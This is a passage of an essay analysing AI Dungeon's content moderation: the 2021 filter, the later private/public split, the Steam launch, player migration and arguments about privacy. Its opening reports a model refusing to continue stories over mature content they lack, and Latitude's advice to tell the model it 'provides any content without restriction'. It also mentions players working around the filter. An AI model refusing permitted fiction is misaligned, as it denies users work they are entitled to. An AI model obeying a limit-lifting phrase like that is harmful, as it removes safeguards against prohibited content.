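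Latitude tries to get rid of these refusals. Hermes 3 70B, a version of Llama, sometimes refuses to continue a story because of mature or violent content that the story doesn't contain. Latitude advises players to tell the model that it is a storytelling assistant that "provides any content without restriction". Latitude also offers Equinox, a version of Gemma trained to refuse less often. The less often the models refuse, the more Latitude has to rely on its own filter to stop the one kind of content it prohibits.

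It is not clear which supplier rules apply in 2026. Latitude's list names the developers of most models but not the companies that run them, which may have their own rules and filters. Two options, Dynamic Small and Dynamic Large, switch between models that Latitude does not name because it changes them often. An OpenAI model could be among them. A player who chose either option would not know whose rules applied to the next reply.

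## How players and commentators judged the policy

Most public criticism of moderation in AI Dungeon concerns the filter of April 2021, even when it was written after Latitude changed its policy. Several publications reported on the filter within weeks, but there appears to have been little press coverage of the revised policy, which includes the Walls Approach of September 2021 and the rules for published content that Latitude began enforcing in July 2022. The remaining evidence comes from forum posts, app reviews and a wiki. Much of it is undated, and the writers rarely say which rules they are judging.

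### Reactions to the 2021 filter

Players complained mainly about false positives and the loss of privacy, but some also worried about what Latitude would prohibit next. On 26 April 2021, the day the filter went live, a player with the username Wolfe#7442 wrote on Discord that almost everyone might accept a ban on underage content, but was concerned that Latitude's enforcement would be "increasingly and arbitrarily expanded over time" (Utah Business, *Latitude Games' AI Dungeon was changing the face of AI-generated content*). Within weeks, the game's Google Play rating fell from 4.8 to 2.6, according to *NovelAI*, Paige's (2026) review of a rival service.

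Other critics thought the game was still too permissive. In 2021, Screen Rant noted the privacy problem but also warned that AI Dungeon was probably unsuitable for children even with the filter, because its moderation was unfinished and its stories could take unsettling turns.

The fullest description of playing under the filter comes from TV Tropes' *YMMV / AI Dungeon 2*, a wiki page where anonymous contributors collect opinions about the game. They write that numbers below 18, references to school and even the word "melon" could set the filter off. Fearing suspension, players would undo a harmless sentence by the model if it mentioned a child. By this account, Latitude switched at the end of July 2021 to a classifier, a program trained to sort text into categories. The old workarounds mostly stopped working, and players could no longer tell which words to avoid.

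The wiki's contributors add that Latitude removed most of the filter in October 2021 and that triggering the rest no longer affected a player's account. This fits Latitude's announcement of the Walls Approach on 30 September. A wiki is weak evidence, but these contributors disliked the filter and had little reason to flatter the company, so their account gives some outside support to the claim that penalties for private play had ended.

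### The Steam launch of July 2022

Latitude released AI Dungeon on Steam on 28 July 2022, three weeks after it began enforcing its new rules for published content. Players responding to the launch argued mostly about the price rather than the revised policy.

The Steam version cost $30, with a 20 percent discount at launch, and gave buyers unlimited use of Griffin, Latitude's standard model. Players could already use Griffin for free on their phones if they watched an advertisement every ten actions. Buyers who wanted a better model still had to subscribe through Latitude's website or mobile apps. According to TechRaptor's *AI Dungeon Steam Release Prompts Community Backlash* (2022), Latitude could not offer the free version on Steam because Valve does not allow free games that depend on advertising. Many players thought Griffin was poor and objected to paying $30 to remove the advertisements.

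Latitude made the dispute worse by locking threads on the game's Steam forum. Players on Reddit accused the company of closing any thread that criticised the price or the lack of content. Latitude said it had locked threads containing "blatantly false" information but had since stopped. When TechRaptor checked the forum, many critical threads were open.

Cannibal Halfling Gaming's *Weekend Update* (2022), a tabletop gaming news column from 30 July, made the more serious accusation that the developers had started banning people who left negative reviews. The column gives no evidence or examples. TechRaptor's longer article two days later mentions deleted comments and locked threads but no bans over reviews, so the accusation remains unconfirmed. Even without bans, the locked threads were hard to reconcile with Valve's *Steamworks Documentation*, which says players "have a right to express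 their discontent". Valve suggests merging threads about the same problem, which reduces clutter while letting players keep posting.

The launch also revived the anger over private stories. Players reminded potential buyers that Latitude's moderators had read stories flagged by software. Latitude replied that OpenAI had been largely responsible for the practice, which had since ended. By its own account, Latitude had stopped the manual reviews eleven months earlier. The company said it had learned from its relationship with OpenAI and would not repeat its mistakes.

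Latitude claimed that people who learned "what really went down" with OpenAI reacted with "surprise and empathy", which TechRaptor found defensive. Cannibal Halfling Gaming mentioned the "(very serious) privacy failures" without adding that Latitude had changed its policy, and advised readers to spend their money elsewhere. New customers were also unlikely to learn about the change on Steam, where Latitude's note about adult content warned that the models could produce explicit or violent text and described Safe Mode, but did not mention its promise about private stories. Just over two weeks after the launch, intruders found the file of old model requests, which gave players a new reason to distrust the company.

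Few people played the Steam version, which peaked at 363 simultaneous players on launch day, according to SteamDB. By August 2025, SteamDB listed 419 positive reviews and 388 negative ones, but they are weak evidence of what players thought of the policy because they also cover price, bugs and the quality of the writing.

In *What happened to Steam and the Traveler tier?* (2024), Latitude says it later cut its AI costs enough to make Griffin free without limits and the Steam version free as well. It does not mention the backlash as a reason. People who had paid received faster replies, more memory for their stories and two free months of a subscription. Latitude withdrew the game from Steam in early 2024.

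### Later reviews

The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison is a favourable 2024 Google Play review by a player called J P. Pocket Gamer reproduces the review, to which Latitude replied on 20 March 2024. J P had last reviewed the game three years earlier, around the time of the filter dispute, and now found it much better, writing that its developers "seem to respect your time and enjoyment". The page shows that 224 people found the review helpful. But J P praised the game's memory and features and never mentioned moderation, so the review is only weak evidence that the policy had improved.

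The critical reviews on the same page are about other things. One player thought Latitude was trying to end free play and complained that the model forgot the story. Another objected to bugs and repetition. Sensor Tower, which tracks mobile apps, features three App Store reviews, two from the summer of 2021 and one from March 2025. All three are positive, though they complain about lost world descriptions, misunderstood commands and memory. Even in the summer of 2021, some players were apparently enjoying the game without much interest in the dispute.

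Harsher reviews also stayed on the App Store. In a copy of the *AI Dungeon* page, one player writes that "Censorship ruins the game" and another that the developers don't respect users' privacy. The reviews also include a warning that "third party companies" read private stories. The page lists version 1.2.72 of the app, which Latitude released in September 2024, so people considering the game that autumn could still read these reviews. The reviews are undated, however, and players could have written them in 2021. The remark about third parties could refer to the Taskup leak or to the companies that process stories today.

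DreamGen, a competitor, gives one of the few outside descriptions of the revised policy in an undated review of AI Dungeon. The review describes Latitude as "mostly unrestrictive" about private scenarios, with several safeguards for public ones. It presents this as a fact about the product, alongside the price and supported devices. Its list of the game's main strengths includes memory tools, scripting and multiplayer, but not the policy.

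### Did players leave?

Some players moved to other services, of which NovelAI is the best documented example. Former AI Dungeon users founded it during the 2021 dispute, and it offered encrypted stories and few restrictions. Paige's February 2026 review still introduces it as a tool "born from betrayal", and describes the 2021 reviews of private stories without mentioning that Latitude ended them.

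CoreWeave, which supplied NovelAI's computing power, reported in October 2021 that the service had 40,000 registered users and more than 10,000 active subscribers. CoreWeave was promoting its own business and did not count how many of these people came from AI Dungeon. NovelAI let new users load their old story files and continue with the same characters, which would have made switching easier.

Even if all 40,000 of them did, they were at most 4 percent of everyone who had played AI Dungeon, which had passed a million players by February 2020. The comparison is rough, because many of the million had probably tried the game once and left long before the filter. Losing 10,000 paying customers would have hurt Latitude much more than losing 40,000 casual players, but the company did not publish its subscriber numbers for the period.

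NovelAI gained these users over about three months in 2021, mostly or entirely before Latitude announced the Walls Approach. They were reacting to the filter and the staff reviews rather than to the later policy.

People still remembered the events of 2021 when choosing a service. In October 2022, ainiwaffles, NovelAI's community manager, announced an image generator on Reddit. One customer asked whether employees could see what people made with it. A former AI Dungeon player replied that NovelAI had grown out of AI Dungeon's "disastrous handling of Data Privacy" and had no filters or limits. The customer joked that the reply sounded like it came from an employee. The former player was explaining why NovelAI began and did not compare it with AI Dungeon's 2022 rules.

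A TV Tropes contributor makes the broadest claim about the exodus, writing without figures that most of the audience in most regions had moved to competitors by the end of 2022. The contributor names Russia as the exception, because AI Dungeon still offered a free model and economic isolation after the invasion of Ukraine made its rivals hard to use there. If that is right, Russian players stayed with AI Dungeon because of price and access, whatever they thought of the policy.

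HoloAI, another storytelling service, and KoboldAI, a free program that people can run on their own computers, also attracted former players. The only evidence for this is forum remarks, which don't include numbers. KoboldAI's users would be especially hard to count because people who run it at home don't need an account. Running it at home also gives them more privacy than any hosted service can.

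AI Dungeon survived and kept a paying audience. Sensor Tower estimated in late 2026 that the iPhone app was earning between $100,000 and $500,000 a month, with 5,000 to 50,000 new downloads. These figures don't show how many people left in 2021 or whether any of them returned.

### Latitude's claims of improvement

In its apology for 2021, written in 2022 or 2023, Latitude claimed that players now "rarely have issues with our filters", but it gave no numbers. It also said that it had parted ways with employees and consultants whose advice led to decisions it no longer agreed with, and that it hoped to regain players' trust.

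The later reviews are consistent with the claim about filters. A filter as disruptive as the one in 2021 would probably have drawn complaints in 2024 and 2025, but the dated reviews are about memory, bugs and prices. However, there are only a few of them, and Pocket Gamer and Sensor Tower show only a selection. The players who cared most about filters may also have left already, which would reduce complaints even if the filter had not improved.

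The Walls Approach also hides the filter's mistakes. A player who sees a different draft has nothing to report, so a lack of complaints is poor evidence that the filter is accurate.

### The case for separate rules

The following argument for treating private and published stories differently is a reconstruction. Latitude has said something in support of each premise, but it has not set out a complete argument.

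1. A private story reaches no other reader. In 2023, Latitude described private content as "only available to the player who created it".
2. Reading a private story has a privacy cost. Players told Latitude this in 2021, and it agreed.
3. Filters make mistakes. Latitude admits that its current filter is "not always 100% accurate".
4. The model writes part of the text. Latitude has admitted banning players for passages they did not write.

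The conclusion is that Latitude should restrict what the model writes and penalise players only for what they publish.

Given the third and fourth premises, a flagged passage is weak evidence against a player. Reading the story to find out more reduces the player's privacy, as the second premise says, and there is no audience to protect, by the first. Withholding a reply avoids the problem because Latitude does not have to decide whether the player did anything wrong.

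Most of this changes when an author publishes a story. The author has chosen to let other people read it, so a moderator who reads it does not invade the author's privacy. The author has also had a chance to remove anything the model added. Latitude's *AI Dungeon Guidebook* gives another reason for keeping separate controls on writing and browsing: some players like to create sexual content but do not want to see other people's.

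The four premises do not justify any limit on the model in private play. If a story harms nobody because nobody else reads it, Latitude could let the model write anything. To justify its filter for sexual content involving minors, Latitude needs a fifth premise, that some text is bad enough for a company to refuse to produce it even for one reader.

Techdirt's 2021 case study asked how companies should apply their standards to published content and to content that is "solely in the possession of the user", but left the question open. Latitude answers it by applying most publishing standards only to published work and using the model to enforce the one standard that remains for private stories. Techdirt's wording fits AI Dungeon poorly, however, because Latitude stores the story and its suppliers' models write much of it.

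### Objections to the premises

A critic of the first premise can say that generating sexual text about children is wrong even if nobody else reads it. OpenAI's response in 2021 did not depend on whether players published their stories. Sam Altman called such content "not the future for AI that any of us want". A company that runs the model also differs from one that sells notebooks, because its own product writes the words.

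Latitude already accepts much of this, since its policy applies the filter to private stories, but disagreement remains about punishment. A critic might want to ban a player who spends an evening trying to get past the filter, even if every attempt fails. The best reply is that a ban requires reliable evidence of intent, and a story's text can be misleading, as with the player who told Vice about using the game to work through childhood abuse. This is a good reason for caution in ambiguous cases, but it is less convincing when someone types the same explicit request fifty times.

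That example also weakens the fourth premise. The model writes part of the story, but players choose the direction and can type whole passages of narration themselves. Latitude's software receives the player's words before the model replies, so it could record who wrote what. Editing would complicate that record, and a player may only be responding to a scene the model introduced. Shared authorship therefore makes automatic bans unfair, but it does not follow that players are never responsible.

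One objection to the second premise is that privacy lets serious misuse go unseen. Suppose a player uses a private story to rehearse an attack on a real school, with the names of real pupils. The filter for sexual content would not catch it, and Latitude lists no exception for emergencies in its promise not to read private stories.

Human judgement would be valuable in such a case, as Latitude recognises. In the *AI Dungeon Guidebook*, it tells people who publish scenarios that AI can make mistakes but humans "will always have the best sense" of right and wrong. For private stories, it gives up that judgement to protect privacy. The argument against human review is that a violent game is full of imaginary attacks, so reviewers would have to read a great many harmless stories to find one real plan, and would struggle to tell it from a thriller. This probably justifies the absence of routine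 reviews, but an exception for specific, credible threats would affect most players very little.

Players also have reason to doubt that no one else reads their private stories, because they cannot tell from inside the game whether an employee has read one. They can test the promise of no penalties, since they would notice a suspension. Latitude admits that it waited to tell players about the 2021 leak, and it kept readable requests for months before the 2022 breach.

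NovelAI requires less trust because it encrypts saved stories with a key that the company does not hold, as Latitude considered doing with an extra layer of encryption in 2022. NovelAI's staff therefore cannot read the saved stories. But according to Paige's review, unencrypted parts of the story still go to NovelAI's servers whenever the model writes, so users have to trust that the company does not log them. Any hosted service needs some trust, but Latitude could earn more with an independent audit of who can open stories and what its systems keep.

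The third premise, that filters make mistakes, can also be used to argue against Latitude's conclusion, because a filter on the model would block some permitted fiction and so still restrict private writing. The University of Chicago Data Science Institute's *Moderation at the Crossroads* describes research on how people react to moderation in generative AI tools. Fiction writers complained about blocks on violence in historical and fantasy stories, and users got different results from identical requests. One person stopped using the tool for fear of "triggering arbitrary warnings."

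Latitude's best reply is that players have less reason to censor themselves now that they aren't penalized for the filter's mistakes. That depends on the filter staying narrow, and Wolfe#7442 worried on its first day that it wouldn't. Latitude has since expanded its rules for published stories considerably, as that player predicted. Restrictions on private play have mostly loosened since 2021, although Latitude has described the filter inconsistently, which makes it hard for players to be sure where the limit is.
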